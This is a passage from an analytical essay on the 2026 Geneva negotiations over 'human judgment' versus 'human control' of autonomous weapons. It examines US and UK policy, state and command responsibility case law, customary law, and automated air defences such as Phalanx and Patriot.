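Just Security describes a harder case, in which a brigade launches a swarm at a tank formation that scouts spotted twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the swarm may keep searching for individual tanks from the group and, if it does, whether the original human decision still covers the attack. Whether the weapon needs senior approval depends on these questions, and replacing "judgment" with "control" in the directive would not answer them.

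It is unknown whether officials have ever used the standard to refuse or change a weapon for leaving too little room for human judgment. Human Rights Watch, in its 2023 review of the directive, cited 2019 statements by the Pentagon and the Congressional Research Service that no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review. In October 2023 a Pentagon spokesperson declined to tell reporters whether any had since, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

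That silence has several possible explanations. The directive does not cover laboratory work or early experiments, and Breaking Defense reported that even the most advanced American projects were still at that stage in 2023. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the reviews when military need is urgent. Or designers may anticipate the reviewers' objections and avoid weapons that would fail, in which case the standard would be working without visible evidence.

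The American company Anduril's Altius drones might be an example of such restraint. Just Security reports that the drones can find and track targets by themselves and coordinate as a swarm, and that the company has marketed them with an operator "on the loop". Yet in a 2023 interview Anduril's chief executive said that the operator makes the final decision on whether to attack. If so, an army is using a potentially autonomous weapon as a semi-autonomous one. But the interview doesn't show that the directive caused this restraint. Technical limits, customers' wishes or the company's own caution would explain it equally well.

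Members of Congress may know more than the public, because the law requires the defense secretary to send congressional committees a comprehensive report each year through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out that, contrary to a number of news reports, American policy does not prohibit such weapons.

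The defense bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June 2026 would bring "judgment" even closer to control. According to the Arms Control Association, it would require weapons to allow supervision by human operators, include methods for intervention or termination, have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, and keep records of how they selected targets. The rules on supervision and intervention could exclude the anti-radar munition that nobody can contact after launch, unless the courts or the Pentagon read them loosely. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, and the testing office that would check compliance faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

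In Britain, the Ministry of Defence's directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, makes designated senior officers responsible for applying the principles of the 2022 policy across the armed forces. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions also requires the United Kingdom to review whether new weapons are lawful. The United States is not a party to that protocol and conducts its legal reviews as a matter of policy.

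In a September 2026 speech, the British delegate said that a person with legal responsibility must judge the expected effects of an attack, and that the armed forces then put that judgment into effect through "measures of control". These measures may apply to the weapon itself or to how and where it is used. The delegate called human mechanisms of control only one part of a broader set, so a limit built into the software or the system of governance could also count.

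That is much more demanding than the lenient condition for "involvement", which any contribution by anyone would satisfy. It also resembles the American procedure, in which a judgment about effects is followed by limits on the weapon. On this evidence, the swarm would face similar questions in London and Washington despite the different words. The main difference an outsider can see is procedural, since the American directive names the officials who must approve particular classes of weapon.

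### Does the noun matter, or the list that follows it?

Norway and Pakistan made the best case for the word "control" in the September debate. Norway's delegate argued that autonomy lets armies hand over more and more human tasks, and that theyardstick of "human control" keeps attention on what people must still do. People must interpret the law, apply it to the facts, and be able to make the weapon follow their conclusion. A decision before activation will sometimes be enough, but the duty of constant care for civilians can require a new assessment when circumstances change.

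Pakistan's delegate distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, the ability to act. If a rule requires only care, a commander who thought diligently about an attack has complied, "whatever the system was capable of doing". Pakistan similarly worried that the chair's draft, which allowed direct or indirect control "provided" that humans determined the use would be lawful, could let that determination become a substitute for control.

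The mine and the swarm are examples of what worried Pakistan. The officer who studied the shipping traffic acted with care, but cannot correct the mistake when a ferry with the wrong acoustic profile approaches. If the final text had contained only a requirement for judgment and care, the choice of noun would have made a difference to civilians.

Both delegations nevertheless treated the wording as negotiable. Norway said it was "not dead set on one specific formulation" and could accept the reordered phrase if the surrounding paragraphs preserved the essence of human control. Pakistan thought it was closer to its opponents than it seemed, because the Americans had proposed that people give effect to their judgments through direct or indirect control. But Pakistan still disagreed with them about what "giving effect" requires.

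Denmark's delegate said that IHL contains no explicit rule demanding human judgment and control, but that complying with IHL always requires some human involvement. As long as the text reflected this properly, Denmark could be "flexible on the term used". Human Rights Watch, which wants a much stricter treaty than Denmark has asked for, had made a similar point in January 2026. It called for a ban on weapons that by their nature lack meaningful human control, but accepted the longer phrase about judgment and control in the text because "the characterization is more important than the specific term".

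In September Human Rights Watch strongly recommended adding "human" to both nouns, though it described many of the chair's other revisions as fine-tuning. Denmark welcomed the deletion of a limit on how many attacks a weapon may make by itself, while Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC wanted the limit restored. For the swarm, that limit could matter more than the choice of noun, because if the swarm needed new authorisation after three attacks, someone would have to look at the district again before the fourth.

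Other disputed measures would also treat the six weapons differently. The ICRC wanted to limit the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. The anti-radar munition would probably meet this requirement because it homes in on military radars, but a swarm looking for civilian trucks that soldiers were using would not. The United Arab Emirates supported the rule that a human must authorise substantial changes to a weapon's mission parameters. Israel wanted to prohibit only changes that would violate IHL, so that a weapon could adjust its mission within limits set in advance.

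Sceptics of new rules also give the choice of word less weight, though for a different reason. Australia's delegate described control and human judgment as a means of complying with IHL, not a separate legal obligation. Israel wanted the text to focus on the legal outcome rather than how people reach it. It was concerned that the phrase "human judgment and control" could suggest ongoing control over a weapon's operation, but its amendments to the list of measures would have had more effect on which weapons a state could use. It proposed that the measures "can include, where appropriate" the items on the list.

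Delegations disagreed about whether that list should bind them. The ICRC said that every measure on it is required, although the details will vary, and that the text sets no maximum area or duration. Canada did not regard the measures as cumulative obligations, and Australia could not support wording that required them in all circumstances. The American delegation took a position in between. It considered it always necessary to assess the effects and limit civilian harm, and it objected to the draft's wording that people "can" limit a weapon's effects, because they need to actually limit them. But it wanted to require a way of intervening only "to the extent feasible".

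Whether the anti-radar munition is permitted under "control" depends on that last phrase. If intervention is mandatory, the munition may be used only with a radio link. If intervention is required only where feasible, the user can argue that no link would survive the enemy's jamming, and the munition remains permitted under "control" as well as "judgment".

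## What "control" means in the law of state and command responsibility

The choice of noun could affect who is responsible for the harm autonomous weapons do, even if it seldom changes which weapons a state may use. International lawyers already use "control", but not "judgment", to decide when a state is responsible for an armed group's acts and when a commander is liable for soldiers' crimes. A government's lawyers might therefore fear that a text about "human control" would make the state or its officers liable for whatever an autonomous weapon does.

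Suppose the gun at the air base misidentifies a hang-glider as a drone and kills the pilot. The law treats the state's responsibility and the officer's criminal liability separately, and neither depends on whether anyone controlled the gun in the sense that diplomats in Geneva argue about.

### The state and its armed forces

The usual starting point is the Articles on State Responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. They are not a treaty, but courts treat much of their content as customary law. A state commits a wrongful act when conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. Attribution is the legal link between the conduct and the state.

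Article 4 makes the conduct of any state organ the conduct of the state. Armed forces are organs, and Article 7 covers them even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. The officer who switched on the gun therefore acted as the state. The pilot's family or government would have to show a breach, such as a failure to take feasible precautions, but would not have to show that anyone controlled the gun when it fired.

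In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing 290 people. Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice (ICJ). The two governments settled in 1996, and the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families without admitting legal liability. The governments had disagreed about whether the attack was lawful, but there was never any doubt that the crew had acted for the United States. There would have been no more doubt if the ship's defences had been firing automatically.

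Control enters the law of attribution through Article 8, which deals with people who are not state organs. A state answers for a person or group acting on its instructions or under its "direction or control". Three judgments set out how much control that takes:

- **Nicaragua (1986).** The United States had financed, trained and armed the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, and had helped to choose their targets. The ICJ held that this was not enough to attribute the contras' violations to Washington. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the rebels committed them.
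- **Tadić (1999).** The appeals judges of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had to decide whether the Bosnian war was international, because some of the charges depended on it. They used a looser test, "overall control", under which a state must do more than finance and equip an organised armed group. It must also help to organise, coordinate or plan the group's military actions, but need not direct each operation.
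- **Bosnian Genocide (2007).** The ICJ accepted that overall control might be suitable for classifying a conflict but rejected it for attribution, because it would make states responsible for too much. Applying its own stricter test, the court found that Serbia had not had effective control of the Bosnian Serb forces that killed more than 7,000 men and boys at Srebrenica.

In all three cases the judges asked about a state's control over other people. Article 8 likewise refers to "a person or group of persons", not to weapons. The Nicaragua judgment also dealt with naval mines, which are a close parallel to autonomous weapons. The ICJ held the United States responsible for mines in Nicaraguan ports because people acting on American instructions had laid them under the supervision of American agents. The court did not ask who controlled a mine when a ship set it off.

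Bérénice Boutin, a scholar of international law, makes a similar argument in *State Responsibility in Relation to Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). She bases a state's responsibility on the conduct of the people who develop, buy and use a system, so she does not need to treat the software as an agent whose conduct must be attributed separately.

Article 8 could still matter if a state gave autonomous weapons to a militia but kept the ability to change the target list or cancel an attack from its own headquarters. A court might well treat that ability as evidence of effective control over the militia's operation. The evidence would be the radio link and what the state did with it, so calling the arrangement "judgment" would not change the state's legal position.

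Attribution also seems to have worried nobody in the debate of 1 September 2026. According to the two United Nations transcripts, the delegates who resisted "human control" did not mention attribution. Australia, which preferred the newer phrase "control and human judgment", said it could accept a reference to the law applicable in armed conflict because that would cover other legal frameworks "such as the law of state responsibility".

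### The commander and the crimes of others

Command responsibility makes superiors criminally liable when they fail to prevent or punish crimes by people under their effective control. The Nicaragua judgment also uses the phrase "effective control", but the test in command responsibility is different. It concerns one person's power over others, and the result is a criminal conviction rather than state responsibility.

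The leading case is Čelebići, named after a prison camp in central Bosnia where guards killed and tortured Bosnian Serb detainees in 1992. The Yugoslav tribunal's 1998 judgment required that a superior had a subordinate, knew or had reason to know of the crimes, and failed to take necessary and reasonable measures against them. Effective control meant the material ability to prevent or punish the crimes. The judges convicted Zdravko Mucić, who ran the camp in practice, regardless of his formal appointment. They acquitted Zejnil Delalić, who was more prominent and had influence in the area but did not command the guards.

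Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court (ICC), similarly makes a military commander liable for crimes by forces under their "effective command and control" if the crimes result from a failure to control those forces properly. The mental requirement, that the commander at least "should have known" about the crimes, is lower than for most crimes in the statute.

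Even so, the duty has limits. In 2016 the ICC convicted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader, of crimes his troops had committed in the Central African Republic. The appeals judges acquitted him in 2018 by three votes to two. They held that a commander need not take every conceivable measure, and that the trial judges had paid too little attention to the difficulties of commanding troops from another country.

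If the officer at the air base had no way to stop the gun, nobody could fairly blame them for failing to stop it. A prosecutor would have to look at the earlier decision to use a gun that could not be stopped, which puts the officer's own conduct at issue.

Command responsibility also requires a crime by a subordinate. A gun has no intentions and commits no crimes, so it can't be the subordinate. Thompson Chengeta, a legal scholar who supports a requirement of meaningful human control, argued in *Accountability Gap* (2016) that the doctrine applies between human commanders and human subordinates, and that a fighter's relationship to an autonomous weapon is that of a person to a weapon. Michael Schmitt, an American military lawyer who opposes a ban, reached a compatible conclusion in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013). He argued that someone can be responsible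 for an autonomous attack without having controlled the particular engagement, because a person decided how to program the weapon or where to use it. An officer who set the gun to fire at civilian gliders would be guilty as a direct perpetrator.

The Rome Statute requires judges to construe the definition of a crime strictly and forbids them to extend it by analogy, so a treaty requiring "effective control" over weapons should not lead a court to stretch Article 28 to cover them. Article 28 refers to "forces", which is not a natural word for a gun. Sri Lanka's delegate used the treaty phrase in September when she opposed "normalizing the absence of effective control", but she was talking about supervision of a weapon. The United States, Israel, Russia and Türkiye have not joined the ICC, although its jurisdiction can reach their nationals for crimes on a member's territory.

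### The gap that control is supposed to close

The harder problem in criminal law is that there may be nobody to convict. If the officer neither intended to hit the hang-glider nor expected to, the death may not be a war crime. *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap* (2021), by Marta Bo, a specialist in international criminal law, examines this problem for the crime of attacking civilians. The difficult cases are those in which a user foresees and accepts some risk that the weapon will strike civilians, because lawyers disagree on whether accepting a risk is enough for intent under the Rome Statute.

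Supporters of "control" often argue that it is needed to establish accountability. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026), delivered in March, argued that meaningful accountability requires meaningful human control over weapons. Panama's delegate said in September that the concept is necessary to determine who would be legally responsible for a violation. The group's chair was more guarded. In a Reuters report that ThePrint carried in March, he attributed to others the view that new rules must close "supposed accountability gaps" in a body of law that binds states and individuals.

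The exposure argument has some basis, since some people want the word "control" because they expect it to make liability easier to establish. But a treaty between states would not by itself create a crime or lower the standard of intent. The word would help a prosecutor only indirectly, because a person with more control over a weapon usually knows more about what it will hit, and that knowledge can support a conviction.

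In *War Torts* (2016), the American law professor Rebecca Crootof drew a different conclusion from the gap. She proposed that states pay for serious harm done by autonomous weapons even if no individual is proven guilty, much as a company may be liable for a dangerous activity. Her proposal would expose states to far more liability than the word "control" would, and it would work equally well under a treaty that used "judgment".

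The United States holds that accountability belongs in the chain of command. Its 2020 statement to the expert group, *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, recommended conducting operations under a clear operational chain of command as one way of ensuring accountability. Mako and Al-Thani, writing for the Lieber Institute, report a further American argument that too much emphasis on technical control over machines can obscure the rule that commanders and operators are accountable for lethal decisions. This almost reverses the exposure theory. Officially, at least, the United States defends "judgment" on the grounds that the word keeps responsibility on people.

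### What a new duty could add

A treaty could increase a state's legal exposure without changing the rules on attribution or command responsibility, by creating another obligation the state could breach. In the Bosnian Genocide case, for example, the court did not attribute the Srebrenica killings to Serbia, because the killers were neither its organs nor under its effective control. But it found that Serbia had breached its separate duty under the Genocide Convention to prevent genocide, because Serbia had influence over the Bosnian Serb leaders and had not tried to use it.

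A duty to keep control over weapons could work in the same way. Under the general law of state responsibility, a state can breach an obligation without causing harm or being at fault, unless the obligation makes harm or fault a condition of breach. If a treaty required that users always be able to deactivate a weapon in time, a state would breach it by firing the anti-radar munition that nobody can contact after launch, even if the munition destroyed only an enemy radar. If the treaty required only that users assess the expected effects, a state that had done so carefully would have complied.

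That is a real difference in exposure, mainly for armed forces that already own such weapons. But it comes from the mandatory stop measure, which a negotiator could attach to either "control" or "judgment". In September the American delegate objected to both on legal grounds, saying that control and human judgment "are not and should not be legal rules or standards" and that the United States could not support a standard based on them that required a set of measures. The United States would have had less reason to include "judgment" in that objection if it thought the word legally harmless.

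No such treaty duty exists yet, and Løvold reports that the legal status of the instrument planned in November is still undecided. A state could also decline to join whatever emerges.

A text can also create legal exposure less formally, by serving as evidence. Suppose a widely accepted text lists limits on area, duration and target type as ways to exercise control, and the officer at the air base set no limit on duration. Lawyers for the pilot's family could ask why, even if the text were not a binding treaty, because a respected list of precautions helps to show what was feasible, just as an industry standard helps to show what a careful engineer would have done.

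Records would matter here as much as wording. On the day the experts discussed accountability, Utrecht University and the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security proposed that states keep operational logs detailed enough to reconstruct how a weapon functioned, according to the United Nations transcript. For the gun, logs might show the sector it covered, the profile it matched and how long the echo was visible before it fired. The British delegate wanted to replace "traceable" with "explainable" in the text. She noted that traceability usually means reconstructing the data and logic behind a system's output, not tracing a weapon to an accountable person. Either kind of record could embarrass a defence ministry, as could the written assessment of civilian risk that a duty of judgment would produce.

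The United States and Britain are the best test of whether fear of negligence claims shapes governments' wording, and they do not fit the theory well. American courts have largely blocked such claims. In 1992 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of claims by relatives of Flight 655's victims against the government and the companies that had helped to build the ship's air-defence system, because American law bars claims arising from combat. British ministers face more risk. In 2013 the UK Supreme Court let negligence claims against the Ministry of Defence go to trial, including one over a British tank that fired on another in Iraq. The claimants in the tank case alleged that the ministry should have provided better equipment and training for telling friend from foe.

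If such claims drove the choice of noun, we would expect Britain to avoid "control" more carefully than the United States does. But the British delegate presented her "measures of control" as part of how people remain legally accountable. This is some evidence against a simple link between lawsuits and vocabulary, though it covers only two countries, and both may have other reasons for their wording.

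### Is control already the law?

A rule of customary law forms when states consistently follow a practice and accept that the law requires it, an acceptance lawyers call *opinio juris*. Such a rule binds nearly every state, whereas a treaty binds only the states that join it. A government that does not want a duty of control therefore has more to fear from a claim that the duty already exists under customary law than from a proposal to create one by treaty.

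Türkiye opened the September debate on the human role by saying that human control over the use of force is not an established rule of customary law, because practice is still forming, although it fully agreed with such control as policy. According to the United Nations transcript, the American delegate immediately took up the argument and objected to a draft that placed the human role under "international law" in general. The delegate was concerned that the broad reference was "perhaps an effort to indicate that they have some legal status". Neither Türkiye nor the United States is a party to Additional Protocol I, which contains the most detailed rules on attacks, so both have reason to watch for obligations that arise through customary law.

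What diplomats say in such debates has legal weight. In its 2018 conclusions on how to identify customary law, the International Law Commission listed states' public statements, and their conduct in connection with resolutions adopted at conferences, among the evidence of *opinio juris*. It also recognised the persistent objector, a state that objects to a rule while the rule is forming and is not bound by it for as long as it keeps objecting. The objection must be clear and known to other states. A state can build this defence by refusing a word on the record year after year.

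Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* records that the chair moved "context-appropriate human judgement and control" from the part of the draft on existing IHL to the part on obligations specific to autonomous weapons. The move made the formula look more like a new duty and made it harder to argue that it merely described existing law. The question of whether to restate existing law or create new rules came up again at the review conference in November. Løvold reports a draft under which a new protocol would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and develop new rules only "where necessary".

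Although "codify" sounds modest, codifying a duty of control implies that the duty already existed, in which case it could bind states that never join the protocol. A persistent objector may therefore be safer with an openly new rule, which it can avoid by not joining.

Both sides can find support in the September report. The chair described control and human judgment as "a requirement" to ensure compliance with the law when presenting the report to the committee that prepared the review conference, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Türkiye had already recorded its contrary understanding.

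Customary law also offers the best legal explanation for treating "judgment" and "control" differently. The expert group had endorsed human judgement in 2019 but never "human control". A state that repeated the first phrase therefore conceded little more, but accepting the second in 2026 would have given future lawyers new evidence of custom. This is an inference, since the American delegate did not say that "judgment" was safer, but it fits the record better than a fear of attribution does.

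### Control over effects

States that deny a rule of control are not all rejecting the same claim. Israel told the group that judgment and control are possible means of complying with IHL, not "a standalone rule of IHL", and that existing law is sufficient for any weapon with autonomous capabilities. The ICRC made a narrower claim than the one Israel rejected. It said that IHL requires control over a weapon's effects, and it did not regard this as a new rule or standard.

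The ICRC's argument starts from rules that states accepted long before the Geneva talks. Additional Protocol I prohibits attacks with weapons whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the law requires. The rules of proportionality and precautions also imply that an attacker must be able to anticipate and limit a weapon's effects, because the attacker has to anticipate them to assess proportionality and may need to limit them to act on that assessment. The ICRC uses "control" to mean this ability to anticipate and limit effects.

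On this reading, the officer at the air base did not need to be holding a stop button when the hang-glider appeared. France took much the same view in September. Its delegate said that IHL requires a commander to reasonably anticipate a weapon's effects and direct them at a specific military objective, and derived a duty of control from that. Bulgaria's delegate also said that the requirement concerns the effects of weapons rather than constant control.

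Israel could accept nearly all of these underlying rules without calling them control. The dispute is then over what the label adds. If control only means complying with the rules on attacks, it adds no legal exposure beyond what those rules already create. If it is a separate duty, a state could breach it through an attack that harmed no civilians and broke no other rule. Czechia's delegate took the first position, saying that control and judgment create no independent standard, but added that people must still make the legal assessment and may not hand it to another autonomous system.

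Egypt had proposed wording in March meant to satisfy both camps. It began with the purpose, "to ensure compliance with IHL", and then said that human judgement and control throughout a weapon's life cycle "is required". Egypt's delegate argued that putting the purpose first answered the worry about a separate rule while keeping the duty mandatory. It answers only part of that worry, because "required" would still have let a lawyer argue that the absence of control is itself a breach.

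The ICRC has been fairly open about the limits of existing law. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), it asked for prohibitions that are "additional and complementary to existing IHL", including a ban on autonomous weapons that people trigger by their presence or that have people as their target profile. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of violations, for example against wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also fears that police forces would adopt them. Presenting this ban as new law makes the ICRC's claim about control over effects more credible, because the ICRC is not describing everything it wants as an existing duty.

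In *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (2016), Crootof saw some value in the phrase's vagueness but argued that IHL should set a floor for its meaning. Otherwise, states could agree on a form of human control that fit the phrase but protected civilians less than the existing rules do.

### Judgment before a court

The legal history of "judgment" mostly favors commanders. In 1944 the German general Lothar Rendulic laid waste to the Norwegian province of Finnmark during a retreat because he expected Soviet troops to follow, but they did not follow as he had feared. In 1948 an American military tribunal at Nuremberg convicted him on other charges but acquitted him of the charge over Finnmark. It found that, given the danger as it appeared to him at the time, he could honestly have concluded that the destruction was necessary.

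Later courts made the test more objective. In its 2003 judgment against Stanislav Galić, who commanded Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo, the Yugoslav tribunal asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's circumstances, making reasonable use of the information available, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. Lawyers usually call this the reasonable commander standard. It protects an officer whose sensible decision turns out badly, but not one whose decision was honest but unreasonable.

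If no one had ever flown a hang-glider near the air base, the officer who switched on the gun at noon would probably not be held responsible. But an officer who knew of a gliding club beyond the fence and never asked when it flew would risk being held responsible, even if they sincerely believed the sky was empty.

Proposals in the September drafting differed on whether people must act honestly or reasonably. The United States wanted people to consider the relevant factors "in good faith based on the information available at the time", words taken from the group's 2019 report. In March it had proposed "good faith human judgement and care" in place of control. Israel spoke of information "reasonably available", and Canada suggested effects that people can "reasonably" anticipate. The word "reasonably" would let a court examine what the officer should have found out. If a text required only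 "good faith", a state could argue that the club's timetable didn't matter because the officer had never seen it. That argument would be weak under the Galić test, which would still apply as part of existing law.

The standard protects an officer for longer with an autonomous weapon than with a rifle, because a court examines what the officer knew when deciding to use the weapon, which may be three hours before it fires. Ireland's delegate warned that a determination made once, before activation, becomes "progressively less meaningful" as the weapon keeps operating. If an officer can fulfil a duty of judgment at noon, what happens at three o'clock is largely outside the court's inquiry. A duty of control would require the court to consider those later events, at least if the officer could have stopped the weapon.

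This is the strongest version of the argument that "judgment" lowers exposure, but it holds only where the text lets the judgment end at activation. Norway's amendment would have required people to reassess when circumstances changed, so an officer who ignored gliders gathering at two o'clock would have failed in their judgment. A duty of control can also be lenient, because the duty to take precautions extends only to what is feasible. Singapore's delegate reminded the group that the legal standard is prospective and does not require perfect prediction. A commander who had done everything feasible to control a weapon would have a good defence whether the text said "control" or "judgment".

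Sri Lanka's delegate thought that "judgment" exposes individuals to liability more than "control" does. She argued that liability for war crimes depends on intent and knowledge, so putting human judgment first keeps the decision-maker answerable. If control is reduced to a technical exercise, she said, it becomes very hard to hold a commander responsible for an algorithm's failure. She may have overstated the effect of word order, but someone who is legally required to judge an attack's expected effects, and who records the result, creates evidence of what they knew.

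Three of the governments that resisted a duty of control also objected to a proviso in the chair's draft requiring people to determine that the use will be lawful. The United States accepted that people must make certain judgments in good faith, but said that existing law does not require a specific determination of compliance and that making one is not always possible in practice. Russia asked who would decide whether someone had forecast the consequences correctly. Israel proposed the words "provided that the use of laws will comply with applicable IHL", which would not require anyone to judge compliance beforehand.

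## Protecting automated defences already in service

The American objection that people can't always determine in advance whether an attack will be lawful is easiest to understand through the example of a warship under missile attack. The crew may have less than a minute to respond, and many navies let a gun fire at the missile without human approval. A strict rule about control would ban that automatic mode. Governments might therefore avoid the word "control" to protect weapons they already own and don't intend to give up.

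A strict rule about judgment would ban the same mode, which suggests a problem with this explanation. But negotiators may fear one word more than the other even when lawyers could read both strictly, so it helps to know what these weapons do and which governments have spoken up for them.

### What the machine does and what the crew can do

The American Phalanx combines two radars and a six-barrelled gun on one mount. One radar searches for approaching objects, and a computer works out from their speed and course whether they threaten the ship. The other radar tracks both the target and the outgoing rounds, so the computer can correct the gun's aim during firing. In automatic mode, the mount goes through the whole sequence by itself. The crew decide when to switch that mode on, and they can hold fire or go back to a mode in which the gun fires only on command.

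Patriot defends a much larger area with a truck-mounted radar, several launchers and a cabin where soldiers watch a screen. Its software uses height, speed and flight path to classify each object the radar tracks, for example as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radar missile. In semi-automatic mode, a soldier must order each launch. In automatic mode, the computer launches at anything that meets its criteria unless a soldier stops it. The soldiers choose the mode and can mark a track as friendly, but they usually can't see the aircraft and must work from the software's symbols.

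Israel's Iron Dome, which intercepts short-range rockets, also predicts where each rocket will land and normally ignores those heading for open ground, to save interceptors. By most published accounts, an operator approves or cancels each launch. Residents of Sderot, an Israeli town next to Gaza, get about fifteen seconds' warning of a rocket, so the operator has to take the software's predictions largely on trust, including any that a rocket can safely be ignored.

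### How many seconds there are

A ship's radar can't detect a low-flying missile until the missile comes over the horizon. For radar waves, which bend slightly around the earth, the distance to the horizon in kilometres is about 4.12 times the square root of the height in metres. A radar 20 metres above the sea has a horizon 18.4 kilometres away, and a missile flying at 5 metres adds another 9.2:

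4.12 × (√20 + √5) ≈ 28 km

The missile covers that distance in about 92 seconds at 300 metres per second, a little under the speed of sound, and in 31 seconds at 900 metres per second.

The crew get only part of this time. Suppose the radar and software need ten seconds to detect the missile and track it steadily, and the gun must open fire when the missile is 2 kilometres away. That leaves the crew about 75 seconds for the slower missile and 18 for the faster one. The 18 seconds is slightly less than Lavender's operators reportedly spent on each target. If four fast missiles arrive together, the crew have under five seconds for each. Doubling the height of the radar would add less than 8 kilometres to its detection range, or about eight and a half seconds at the higher speed. A radar on an aircraft or another ship could add far more, as long as the data link works.

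An attack during the 1991 Gulf War shows that people can sometimes make the decision in that time, and that an automatic defence can hit a friendly ship. Iraq fired a Silkworm, a subsonic anti-ship missile, towards the American battleship *Missouri*. The crew of the British destroyer *Gloucester* had about a minute and a half to decide whether the radar echo was a missile or a returning American aircraft, and they shot the missile down. Nearby, the Phalanx on the American frigate *Jarrett* was in an automatic mode and fired at the cloud of metal strips that the *Missouri* had released to confuse the missile. Several rounds hit the battleship.

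A person can sometimes judge whether to fire at a single slow missile, but nobody could judge every shot fired at a fast salvo. A sailor can stop the gun in less time than it takes to assess a target, particularly if they already know that a friendly helicopter is in the air. The most useful decision usually comes earlier, when the captain considers whether the danger of a missile attack justifies using automatic mode with friendly or civilian aircraft nearby.

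### What Singapore and Finland objected to

In Geneva in September 2026, Singapore objected to an Irish amendment that would require people to keep the capacity to give effect to their judgment "throughout the operation of the system". According to the United Nations transcript, Singapore's delegate said this seemed to require constant human control, which contradicted the very notion of autonomy and was impossible in practice when an air defence crew had only seconds to intervene.

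Finland shared the concern, and its delegate said Germany did too. The delegate thought the Irish clause might require that an operator be able to intervene at any point, but all weapons reach a point after which nobody can abort the attack. For a burst from a ship's gun, that point comes when the rounds leave the barrel, a couple of seconds before they reach the target. Finland proposed deleting the words "throughout the operation of the system".

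Norway replied that the clause did not demand constant direct control. When the law requires a judgment, people must be able to apply the result to the weapon at that moment. On this reading, a captain who sees an airliner approaching must be able to switch the gun off but need not approve each burst. The reply answers most of Singapore's objection, but it leaves open what happens when the law requires a new judgment and the crew have only four seconds to make it.

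Singapore and Finland wanted to remove a phrase about timing. The phrase would have caused the same difficulty in a sentence that mentioned only judgment. Neither country objected to the word "control" or took a side on the order of the nouns. Singapore thought the chair's edits were moving in the right direction, and Finland could accept them.

### Two ways to shelter a weapon

A government can also protect an existing weapon by exempting it from a rule or by defining it out of the rule's scope. The American directive does the former. According to the Department of Defense text of 2023, four categories of weapon do not need the two senior reviews:

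- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that protect staffed bases, or ships and vehicles with people aboard, against attacks that are too fast or too numerous to handle otherwise;
- operator-supervised weapons that protect remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels on deployment;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

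The second category closely fits Phalanx and Patriot, and it also covers networked defences whose weapons are some distance from the base. Both defensive categories are limited to "materiel targets", but a crewed aircraft presumably counts as materiel, so people could still be killed.

These weapons are exempt from the senior review but must still follow the rule on human judgment. Officials have to document that a weapon belongs in an exempt category before development and again before fielding. The gun at the air base would be exempt if an operator supervised it. If the plan was for the officer to switch it on and walk away, it would need the senior review.

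These categories may not last. The presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that, according to *Defining Autonomy* (2026) by CSIS, a Washington think tank. The update was therefore due on 3 September, a day before the expert group in Geneva adopted its report. In his letter to the defense secretary, Gallego worried that a rushed revision could endanger American troops, allies and partners, and asked what would offset the risk if the new text shortened testing or reduced operators' room for judgment.

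In Geneva, the dispute over existing weapons has mostly been about the definition of autonomous weapons. At informal consultations under a General Assembly resolution, the chair of the GGE on LAWS said that whether to include existing defensive systems was one of several controversial points, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. The GGE's December 2025 draft postponed the question by allowing for the "possible exclusion of certain types of systems".

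Paragraph 25 of the 2026 report excludes a system from the definition when the personnel who plan, decide on or carry out the attack have themselves determined the specific target or specific group of targets. Delegations spent much of 31 August and 1 September discussing how far this exclusion went. According to the United Nations transcript, Norway understood it to cover one highly individualised target, such as an enemy vehicle with a particular licence plate, or one group in one place, such as a convoy moving down a certain road. On Norway's reading, three named enemy fighters in different parts of the battlefield would not be a "group".

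Brazil wanted the exclusion to apply only if people had also determined the circumstances of the engagement, and the chair tried adding "and the moment of engagement". According to the United Nations transcript of the earlier debate, one supporter of a broad definition thought Brazil's idea might address the worry that excluding fire-and-forget weapons, which need no guidance after launch, would make the definition too narrow. Israel opposed the chair's addition. Its delegate said the essential question was who chose the target, and that the critical judgment was complete once a person had done so.

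China objected for a different reason. Its delegate said that armies have had weapons set off by the target since the First World War, and that no operator can know in advance when they will go off. Making that timing a condition would therefore bring many non-autonomous weapons into the definition.

On 4 September, before the report's adoption, the chair put on record how the group understood the paragraph, according to the United Nations transcript. He said the definition depends on a weapon's capability, not on its primary function or the purpose it was designed for. The group had considered proposals based on function or purpose but had not adopted them. A "specific group of targets", he explained, means one that the personnel identified themselves, such as a particular formation. If people choose only a category and the system picks the objects within it, the system still falls within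 the definition. No delegation disputed this when the chair invited comments.

This reading does little to protect automatic air defences. The officer at the air base chose a category, objects of a certain size and speed, and the gun selected the drone. Phalanx in automatic mode works the same way. The exclusion would more plausibly cover a Patriot launch at one track that a soldier had selected. But the chair put so much weight on capability that it remains unclear whether a battery with an automatic mode falls outside the definition when its crew choose each target by hand.

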